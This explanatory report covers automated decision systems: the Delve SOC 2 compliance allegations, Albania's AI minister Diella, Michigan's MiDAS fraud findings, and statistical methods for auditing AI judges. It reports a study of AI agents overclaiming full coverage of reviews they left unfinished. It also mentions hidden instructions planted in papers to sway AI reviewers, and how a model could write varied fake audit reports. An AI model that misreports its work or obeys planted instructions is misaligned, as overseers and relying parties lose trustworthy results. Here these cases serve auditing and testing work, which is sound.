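Delve had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. Insight removed an article praising the company, according to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026). The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator also dropped Delve and removed the company's profile from its directory. Investors can leave to protect their reputations without establishing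 what happened, so their departure adds little to the evidence.

The AICPA has responded to the wider practice but has made no public finding against Delve. In May 2026 it issued an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm breaks professional standards when its engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because it did not tailor them to each client. The article doesn't name Delve, and the journal had already warned about "fast and easy" reports in February, before DeepDelver's post.

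According to the alert, reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a reviewer can't tell from it that hundreds of others contain the same words. If a reviewer sees signs of risk, such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may select about five engagements and compare them. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early and offer guidance.

Peer review is a slow safeguard. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review every three years, and Lema, a security company, points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. Lema also describes a notice in which the AICPA promises to act against members if auditors in the case turn out to have been unlicensed, outside the peer review programme or in breach of standards.

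The AICPA is also revising the rules for SOC 2. It is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It is running a separate consultation on how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

### How much AI was involved?

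CybersecTools' product directory entry *Delve SOC 2* describes AI agents that capture screenshots, write reports and validate evidence. DeepDelver alleges that the product contained almost no AI and that most "integrations" were places to upload screenshots by hand. Kaushik replied that the platform ran more than 600 automated tests.

If DeepDelver is right, the case illustrates what happens when one firm prepares both the evidence and the conclusion, but it is little help in estimating how often AI judges make mistakes. The few AI features that DeepDelver describes support this reading. More than half the time, the platform's chatbot told the writer that the evidence was insufficient, yet the audit still passed. Another tool answered about 70 per cent of a customer's security questionnaire from the company's policies, and so repeated their false claims about penetration tests and backups.

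A capable language model could have made the alleged practice harder to detect. DeepDelver found the repeated text with a simple search, and peer reviewers now look for identical reports. A model could write 494 reports in different words, with plausible details for each client, even if no tests had been done. Reviewers would then have to check the evidence at its source, for example by asking to see a laptop.

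### How accurately language models check compliance

*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a more limited use of AI, which researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn tested with auditors from PwC Germany. They gave each model a requirement from an accounting standard and relevant passages from a company's financial report, and the model had to decide whether the passages met the requirement. For example, a rule might require a company to disclose any customer debts due in more than a year. A report stating that all customer debts are due within a year complies, because there is nothing to disclose.

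PwC auditors supplied the reference verdicts under a senior colleague's supervision. The main test covered 100 requirements from the international standard IFRS, and the auditors had judged the passages to fail 82 of them. Six models answered under eight prompts. The study scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. GPT-4 averaged 72 across the prompts and reached 77 with the best one.

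Those scores are unimpressive because most of the right answers were "no", so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored between 71 and 74.

The study names Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, as the best at detecting non-compliance. With its best prompt, the model caught 96.25 per cent of the failures, and 80.21 per cent of its "no" answers were correct. These percentages correspond to 77 failures caught, 3 missed and 19 false alarms (they fit a total of 80 failures better than the study's own count of 82). With 100 requirements, the model can have accepted at most one of the roughly 20 passages that complied. It made few false certifications because it rejected almost everything. Always answering "no" would have given an F1 score, which combines the two percentages, of about 89, slightly above the model's 87.5.

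The prompt also had a large effect. Two of the prompts contained the same worked example, about debts due in more than a year, but one gave the answer as "yes" and the other as "no". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 with the first and 35 with the second, while GPT-4 scored 70 and 68. An operator could therefore have halved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by writing one bad example.

A second test used German accounting law and also allowed the answers "unclear" and "not applicable". GPT-4 averaged 59 and reached 76 with its best prompt. Identical scores recur across different models and prompts, which would be surprising if all 120 labelled cases had counted, so these figures deserve less weight. No model handled "unclear" cases successfully, although an auditor needs to recognise when a file lacks the evidence for a decision.

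Berger and colleagues conclude that they are not confident in off-the-shelf models for this work. The models they tested date from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better. But the PwC test measures only whether a text satisfies a rule. A SOC 2 auditor must also find out whether the text is true, and even a model that read documents perfectly would accept well-written minutes of a meeting that never happened.

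### Who answers for a false report

Suppose the start-up states in its SOC 2 report that all its laptops are encrypted. A thief steals one that isn't, and the tenants' bank statements appear online. The start-up signed the description of its systems, so it is responsible for the false statement. But it can point out that it paid specialists, used the wording they recommended and received a favourable opinion from an auditor.

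The platform can say, as Delve did, that customers finalise their own documents and auditors issue the reports. The auditor can say that the start-up supplied the evidence and vouched for it. This is the weakest excuse, because the agency relied on the auditor to test the start-up's statements. If the auditor only checked a dashboard the platform had filled, it may in turn blame the platform.

The agency also chose to accept the report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article by a law firm, notes that organisations that relied on flawed reports may end up liable, and advises them to ask who did the audit, what it covered and whether the findings make sense. It suggests that "zero incidents" across hundreds of companies should invite scrutiny. But the agency sees only one report, in which three months without an incident looks normal. The platform and the auditor see hundreds, so they are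 much better placed to notice the pattern. The agency never agreed to this process, unlike the parties to an AAA arbitration, who consent to an AI draft that a person reviews.

A client may have good security even if nobody tested it. Scape, a software company and Delve customer, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. If so, Scape's audit report may have been correct by luck, but a careless company would have received the same report. DeepDelver says Delve told clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. If no company fails, a buyer can't use the certificate to tell a secure company from a careless one.

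Delve's re-audits could separate them if the new auditors test the controls from scratch. But Delve has offered to introduce the auditors and pay for their work, so a cautious letting agency would want to know who chose the auditor and speak to the auditor directly.

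## State decisions: Albania's AI minister and Michigan's automated fraud findings

Companies that bid for public contracts and workers who claim unemployment benefit can't take their case to a different state, whereas a letting agency that distrusts a supplier's security report can choose another supplier. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that an AI system called Diella would award all of the country's public tenders. The government has published few results since. Michigan, by contrast, rechecked more than 60,000 of the benefit fraud accusations that it had let a program called MiDAS make from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not a language model, but few operators of newer systems have counted their errors as thoroughly.

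### What Rama promised

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama then made it minister of state for artificial intelligence in the cabinet that parliament approved on 18 September. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek report on the announcement, he said Diella would manage and award every tender and rid the process entirely of corruption.

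The argument for using AI in procurement starts from Albania's long history of scandals over public contracts. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, reports that prosecutors have pursued 30 former senior officials in corruption cases and that 10 officials have been convicted. Software has no family ties to bidders and no financial motive to take a bribe. Experts cited by Brojka think AI could also make it harder for outsiders to influence an evaluation and could replace vague marks such as "sufficient" with numbers.

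### What Diella decides in late 2026

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. About a year after its appointment, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in El País (Uruguay), reported that an investigation by BIRN, a network of reporters in the Balkans, had found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

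Later in 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Media and Information Agency's official account of the event, technology would support every step, but people would still make the decisions. Diella is to assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders no longer have to collect certificates. Rama also wants it to oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. He did not specify whether overseeing the evaluation would mean checking the arithmetic or ranking the bidders.

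Diella may not do this work. Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, and Rama has since announced one called Gjoni, which will join Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* also quotes him promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, which he acknowledged was a change from the original idea. The plan has therefore shrunk from a machine that awards contracts to tools for the people who award them, which is much easier to defend.

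### Who may hand over public power

A public official can decide a tender only because a law gives them the power, and they cannot pass that power on unless the law allows it. The Quebec arbitrator broke an agreement between two parties, whereas an official who let software decide without legal permission would be giving away a power that belongs to the legislature.

Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to permit some uses of AI. Brojka lists four: helping draft tender documents, supporting electronic purchasing and auctions, automatically freezing or unfreezing a tender when somebody complains, and monitoring contracts. Choosing the winner is not on the list, so an award by Diella alone would probably need a further change in the law. The amendments also do not name an institution that would be liable if a system went wrong.

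Diella's title of minister makes it harder to establish who is accountable. Parliament can question a human minister or vote to remove one, and a prosecutor can charge one. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and the government has never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible. The question has little practical effect as long as people award the contracts, but a losing bidder would need to know the answer if Diella ranked the bids and an official signed the ranking without reading it.

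The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, but at the launch it gave no details of who would supervise the system or how it would resist manipulation. A bidder would need to know at least which official can overrule a recommendation, and whether that official sees the bids or only Diella's account of them.

### How corruption can move to the people who build the system

Suppose a city wants a footbridge and gets two bids. Firm A asks for €1 million and scores 60 out of 100 for experience. Firm B asks for €1.2 million and scores 100. The lower bid earns 100 points for price and the higher bid earns proportionally fewer, so Firm B gets 83. If price counts for 80 per cent and experience for the rest, Firm A wins by 92 points to 87. If price counts for 60 per cent, Firm B wins by 90 to 84.

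An AI judge would apply either weighting impartially. But someone who knew who was going to bid could set the weights to pick the winner in advance, at a cost to the city of €200,000. The same person could require a type of crane that only one firm owns. On Rama's own figures, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. A single bid can be innocent, but it can also mean that the specification deterred other bidders, leaving even an incorruptible judge with only one bidder to choose.

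Building the system creates further opportunities for corruption. Brojka warns that a model trained on past awards that involved hidden corruption would learn to prefer the same suppliers, and would make the preference look objective. Someone with access to the system could also change its instructions or the company registers it reads. A bribed developer could influence every tender in the country, not just those handled by one official. But far fewer people would have such access than now handle tenders, and a log could record every change they made. That would be a real improvement if someone independent of the agency read the log.

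Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind the AI minister Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies, and more than €40 million in property and cash is subject to seizure orders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the journalists' group OCCRP, reported in August that none of the accused had been indicted. The tenders in question did not cover Diella's development, and El País reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing.

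Even if every charge fails, the case shows how much the promise depends on AKSHI. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Even a system that judged bids perfectly would not protect bidders from this kind of intimidation.

Rama's figures also suggest that a government can sharply reduce uncompetitive procurement without an AI judge. He said that direct negotiation without a published notice fell from 31 per cent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. The government is reporting on its own record, and a competitive procedure can still be rigged, but if the fall is real, it happened before Diella had any part in tenders.

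### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The most detailed public description of it is in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people the agency had accused of fraud. The software used "logic trees", which are chains of fixed tests, and the judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

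MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what employers reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, issued the notices and started collecting the money. Staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but the software could also do them all alone. It usually issued its findings at night.

One source of false alarms was a practice called income spreading. Suppose a warehouse worker has no job for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, correctly claims benefits for those weeks, then earns $1,000 a week for the other seven. Her employer reports $7,000 for the quarter. Spread evenly over all 13 weeks, that is about $538 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in all six weeks she claimed.

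A notice to one plaintiff in the lawsuit listed wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which is what averaging would produce. She later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that the software was wrong about her. The court still treated the notice as evidence that the agency had spread her income evenly across the weeks.

The questionnaire was supposed to clear up such misunderstandings. Claimants who corresponded online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. Failure to answer counted as proof of deliberate fraud under the rules. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied any intention to mislead. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing.

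Michigan's automated fraud findings reversed the burden of proof. An accuser normally has to show that the accused person lied, but the agency needed only a mismatch in its records, and the claimant then had to prove her innocence on a form designed for a computer to read.

The penalty was between two and four times the overpayment. If the warehouse worker's benefit was $362 a week, she would have had to repay $2,172 and could have owed another $8,688 as a penalty, plus interest. If she didn't pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages. The agency also pursued criminal cases, and in July 2017 the state dropped charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017).

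### Advice the agency ignored, and advice it took

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had recommended that MiDAS only draft decisions, which an examiner would then review. An examiner could have approved a draft alone but would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with it. A human would have signed off on each decision, but busy examiners would have tended to agree with the drafts because disagreeing took more work.

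CSG also devised the income-spreading policy and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. But it recommended that the questionnaire explain the accusation, the evidence and the possible penalty. The agency's new form left these out and dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

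The agency had a financial interest in the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The agency was best placed to notice that many findings were wrong, but it was gaining money from them, although this doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to accuse innocent people.

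Federal rules already required civil servants to establish the facts and decide who was eligible, yet the agency ran the system for 22 months. Congressman Sander Levin argued that the automatic findings broke federal law, and the US Department of Labor later questioned their legality.

### What the state's review found

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A partial review the following year concluded that 93 per cent of the findings it rechecked were wrong, a figure that people still quote. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete results, which cover every unappealed fraud penalty the agency imposed during the period.

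| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

In all, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The cases involved 49,910 people.

The second row gives reason to doubt human involvement as a safeguard. Staff made fewer wrong findings than the software, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so their cases may have been easier. Staff could also use the same logic trees, which treated a missing reply as fraud. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy, but a person could comply with that law and still reach the same result by applying the same faulty rule.

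A reversed fraud finding does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Its own interim figures suggest that this claim needs qualification. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. In those cases it could no longer prove an overpayment and did not know whether one had occurred.

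Two smaller groups of interim reversals reveal more about procedure. In 15 per cent of the reversals, staff had managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, the relevant information was already in the file but had arrived after the decision. Phoning claimants or waiting a few weeks before deciding might have prevented more than a fifth of these errors.

The review covered only people whom the agency had accused, so it cannot show how many real frauds MiDAS missed. The agency also did not recheck a similar sample of findings from before 2013, which would have shown how much worse the software was than the staff it replaced.

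### Why the right of appeal did not stop the errors

On paper, claimants had many ways to challenge a decision. They could ask the agency to reconsider, take the case to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. Those who did often won. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions of all kinds that came before them.

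But few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total, and nobody had appealed in the other 62,784. If every appeal had succeeded, roughly a tenth of the wrong findings would have been corrected.

The main obstacle to appealing was that many people didn't know they had been accused. MiDAS could review claims that had ended a year or more earlier, and it posted notices to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to open. Paper notices went to old addresses. In one case the post office returned a notice, and the agency did not resend the questionnaire even after the claimant gave it her new address by phone. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, long after the 30-day appeal deadline. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but it did not include this in the notices.

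Some plaintiffs were partly at fault. One had agreed to receive notices online and admitted deleting the agency's emails, and others had moved without updating their addresses. The agency could reasonably expect people to read their mail, but it is much harder to justify treating an unread message as proof of deliberate fraud and charging a fourfold penalty for it.

Claimants who did read the notices learned little from them. They received two documents with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but neither explained why it thought they had lied. To rebut that accusation, a claimant would need to know which statement was supposedly false.

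Appealing on time did not reliably stop the agency from collecting the debt either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested within the deadline. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the case still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. In September, after finally looking at what he had sent, it declared its original findings void and returned the money.

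Each successful appeal also corrected only one case. A judge who found that averaging had created false wages could clear that person, but MiDAS kept applying the same logic tree to others. The agency could have counted how often each rule led to a reversal and suspended the rules with the most reversals. Appeals can check a high-volume system only if someone uses the results to change it, which the appeals procedure set out later requires.

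### How the lawsuits ended

To settle an early federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collections based on the automated findings and to review those findings. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds left out costs such as late-payment charges and court fees, and one senator pointed to bankruptcies and lost homes. In February 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people who had not claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

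It was harder to hold anyone personally responsible. The state had moved the agency's director to other duties in January 2017. In the federal case that described MiDAS, FAST Enterprises, which had configured the software, argued that the agency had dictated the rules, and CSG argued that it had only given advice and managed the project. In 2020 the district court refused to dismiss the claims on those grounds, since both companies had contributed to the system. It later did not let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected.

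Two agency supervisors then won immunity on appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The federal appeals court found that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and offered them hearings months or years before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate. On this view, a right of appeal that hardly anyone used still helped protect the officials who ran the system. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at the time.

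The state was easier to hold responsible. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman's case that people could claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. Three justices dissented, in two opinions, and would have denied them that remedy. In October the state agreed to settle for $20 million, subject to court approval, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

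Many of the people MiDAS had wrongly accused could not share in that money. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Someone who lost a tax refund in February 2015 would have had to act by August, the month the agency turned off the automatic findings.

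## How to audit an AI judge

Michigan discovered how often its fraud findings were wrong by deciding the cases again. An audit of an AI judge does the same with a sample of cases, but it covers approvals as well as refusals. Ideally, it takes place before the judge has ruled on thousands of people. The auditor needs trustworthy answers to compare with the verdicts, enough cases, and tests of what makes a verdict change.

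### Choosing reference verdicts

Reference verdicts are strongest when they rest on known facts. An auditor can establish those facts by walking the route from the flat to the station, or by planting errors in a file, as the AAAI team did with copies of old papers. If the judge misses a planted error, nobody can argue that the reference verdict was wrong. But planted errors cover only the kinds of fault the auditor thought of, and they may be easier to find than real ones.

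Where a rule calls for judgement, the auditor has to rely on experts, who also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates measured against imperfect human answers show how often the AI disagrees with the human, not how often it is wrong. The same limit applied to the scores of AI judges against UMA's rulings. The paper gives a correction for auditors who know the expert's error rates, but it assumes that the expert and the AI make mistakes independently, which is false if the same document misleads both.

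Experts should rule before they see the AI's verdict, and a second expert should recheck some cases on which the first expert and the AI agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that the first expert and the AI both made.

Earlier decisions are the easiest reference verdicts to obtain, but they provide the weakest evidence. Comparing an AI judge's verdicts with them shows whether it would continue existing practice, including any bias or corruption. This is useful if the operator claims only that its AI decides as its staff did.

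Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that approved every station badge, observed and chance agreement are both 90 per cent, so its kappa is zero.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges in about 541,000 judgements. On a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with the human experts 85 per cent of the time had a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to it. The paper estimates chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 85 per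 cent figure leaves out cases that the experts called a tie. An auditor who drops every unclear case from a test would make a judge look more reliable than it is in the same way.

### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a carbon registry's AI judge rules on 1,000 projects, of which 100 fail the standard. The judge correctly rejects 80 of those 100 and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 that meet the standard.

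| Verdict | Project meets the standard | Project fails the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Rejected | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge's overall accuracy of 93.5 per cent is little use to the people its decisions affect. A buyer wants to know how many certificates are false, which is 20 of 875, or 2.3 per cent. A developer with a good project has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected. But 45 of the 125 rejections are wrong, so a developer who has been rejected has a 36 per cent chance of having good grounds to contest the decision.

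These shares depend on who applies as well as on the judge. If only 20 of the 1,000 projects failed the standard, the same judge would catch 16 and wrongly reject 49 good ones. Three-quarters of its rejections would be wrong, but only 0.4 per cent of its certificates would be false. A vendor who tests a judge on mostly bad projects can therefore truthfully report that its rejections are nearly always right, while the registry that buys it may find that most of them are wrong. An audit report needs to give all four counts and explain how the auditor chose the cases.

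The judge's own rejection rate is also a poor estimate of how many projects are bad. Here it rejects 12.5 per cent when 10 per cent fail. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true failure rate = (share rejected − wrongful rejection rate) / (share of bad projects caught − wrongful rejection rate)

In the example this is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), which gives the correct 10 per cent. The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the auditor had put the wrongful rejection rate at 8 per cent instead of 5, the formula would give 6.25 per cent, and the registry would think about 63 of its projects were bad instead of 100. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends using cases that people have also judged to measure the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad cases, and publishing the margin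 of error. It notes that evaluations usually give a single figure with no margin.

### How many cases to check

That margin depends mainly on the number of cases. For an error rate p and a margin d, at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² cases. If the registry expects 2 per cent of its certificates to be false and wants to be within one percentage point, the auditor needs to draw 753 certificates at random, of which about 15 would be false. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many certificates, or 3,012.

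An auditor who finds no errors cannot report an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. A clean sample of 300 certificates is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1 per cent, and a clean sample of 100 with up to 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, as many as 26 of the registry's 875 certificates could be false.

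A sample large enough for one purpose may be too small for another. Among 753 projects drawn at random, only about 75 would fail the standard, enough to estimate the judge's 80 per cent detection rate to within about nine percentage points. An estimate to within five points would take 246 failing projects. The auditor can get them with less work by planting faults or by checking a larger share of the verdicts most likely to be wrong, as long as the final figures allow for the uneven sampling. For example, an auditor might check all 125 rejections but only 200 of the 875 certificates. If 5 of those 200 were false, the estimate for the whole registry would be about 22 false certificates.

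Expert time is the main expense in an audit. Regen Network's reviews take six to eight hours each, so redoing 753 of them would take more than 4,500 hours. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that one judge's repeated ratings are not independent. Running a few cases many times therefore doesn't replace checking more cases, though operators may be tempted to do it because an AI verdict costs very little. Judging 100 projects eight times produces 800 verdicts but covers only 100 projects.

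### Repeating the same case

Repeat runs show whether a person would have received the same verdict on another try. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then ran the same test again. The model version was fixed, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was set to zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdict (a win for one answer, a win for the other, or a tie) changed on 21.2 per cent of the prompts. The score hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

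Results were least stable in close cases. When another run had scored the two answers equally, 43.4 per cent of results changed on a repeat, compared with about 5 per cent when that run had scored one answer clearly higher.

Other judges are much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents that had left a review unfinished, according to whether each report admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them. Deciding whether a report admits something is probably easier than choosing between two similar answers, and the judge was also a newer model. A stability figure from one task can't be assumed to hold for another, so the auditor has to measure stability on the operator's own cases.

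Repeat runs can also show which cases to escalate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised judge called Jev, which gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on a set of chemistry answers, Jev's verdict changed at least once in about 3 per cent of cases, and in all of those cases its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A registry using such a judge could send every case in that range to a person.

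An AI judge can give the same verdict every time and still be bad. When Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning, repeat runs differed on only 2 to 7 per cent of prompts, depending on the other instructions. But in the simplest version, ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent of results. If a registry counted ties as failures, it would reject many more applicants because of this small change to the prompt.

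### Changing what should not matter, and what should

After repeating a case, the auditor changes it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of tests. Some alter only the layout, wording or length, and the verdict should stay the same. Others rewrite the material so that it clearly breaks the rule, and the verdict should change. An audit needs both, because a judge that approves everything would pass every test of the first kind.

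The order of the material is the simplest thing to vary. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19.2 points, so one position won about 69 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, a much newer and larger model, was off by 8.3. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when the test was repeated, so an auditor who relied only on repeat runs would have thought it one of the best judges. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these results may not hold for the same models in ordinary use.

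Presentation order affects verdicts more on hard cases. Among the 16 judges tested this way, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9 per cent on the chatbot comparisons to 17 per cent on a harder set. In a dispute between a roofer and a shop owner, an auditor could put the roofer's exhibits first in one run and the owner's first in another. The operator can do the same in daily work and escalate any case in which the two verdicts differ.

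The wording of the operator's instructions can also change verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after subtracting the disagreement that appeared when a judge received identical instructions twice. The drop was about three times as large for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 as for the next-worst task. Coherence remained the least stable task even with only two grades, so the vagueness of the quality probably matters as well as the number of grades. A registry can expect steadier verdicts on "does the file contain a land title?" than on "is the baseline reasonable?"

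The evidence on rewording the claims themselves is more reassuring, at least when the rewording is neutral. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested how well two models could find the step at which a task had gone wrong, before and after another model neutrally paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1 to 62.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6 to 58.9, changes small enough to be due to chance. But Gal's abstracts, reworded to win approval, raised AI reviewers' scores. An auditor should therefore test both neutral paraphrases and wording designed to win approval, including the hidden instructions that authors have planted in papers.

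### Length and the judge's own prose

Research conflicts on whether an answer's length is related to an AI judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no link, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, because Bellibatlu and colleagues used human votes from the same collection of chatbot answers, and people had chosen the longer answer in roughly 70 per cent of usable comparisons. Judges that usually agreed with people should also have chosen longer answers fairly often, so the correlation may be missing something.

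Other tests do find that length affects verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer, correctly, when it was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging images and text together were swayed more by padding than by order. The useful test is therefore to add filler but no facts to a file. If the padded version passes more often, developers will soon learn to pad their files.

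Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is hard to measure. If a model gets a maths problem wrong and later prefers its own answer to a correct one, it may be recognising its own style, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges those of another model of similar ability. On one set of maths problems, this reduced the measured self-preference by 98.76 per cent on average. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, 7 of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

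*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that models favoured model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, a registry can't remove the bias by choosing a judge from a different company than the one whose chatbot its applicants use. A farmer who writes a project plan without a chatbot would still be at a disadvantage. The auditor can test for this by having the judge assess three versions of the same facts, written by a person, the judge's own model and another model.

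### Looking for groups with more errors

An average error rate can hide a group that bears most of the errors. In the registry example, the judge wrongly rejected 45 of 900 good projects, or 5 per cent. Suppose 90 of the good projects came from small farming cooperatives, including 27 of the 45 that were wrongly rejected. The judge would then have rejected 30 per cent of the cooperatives' good projects, but only about 2 per cent of everyone else's.

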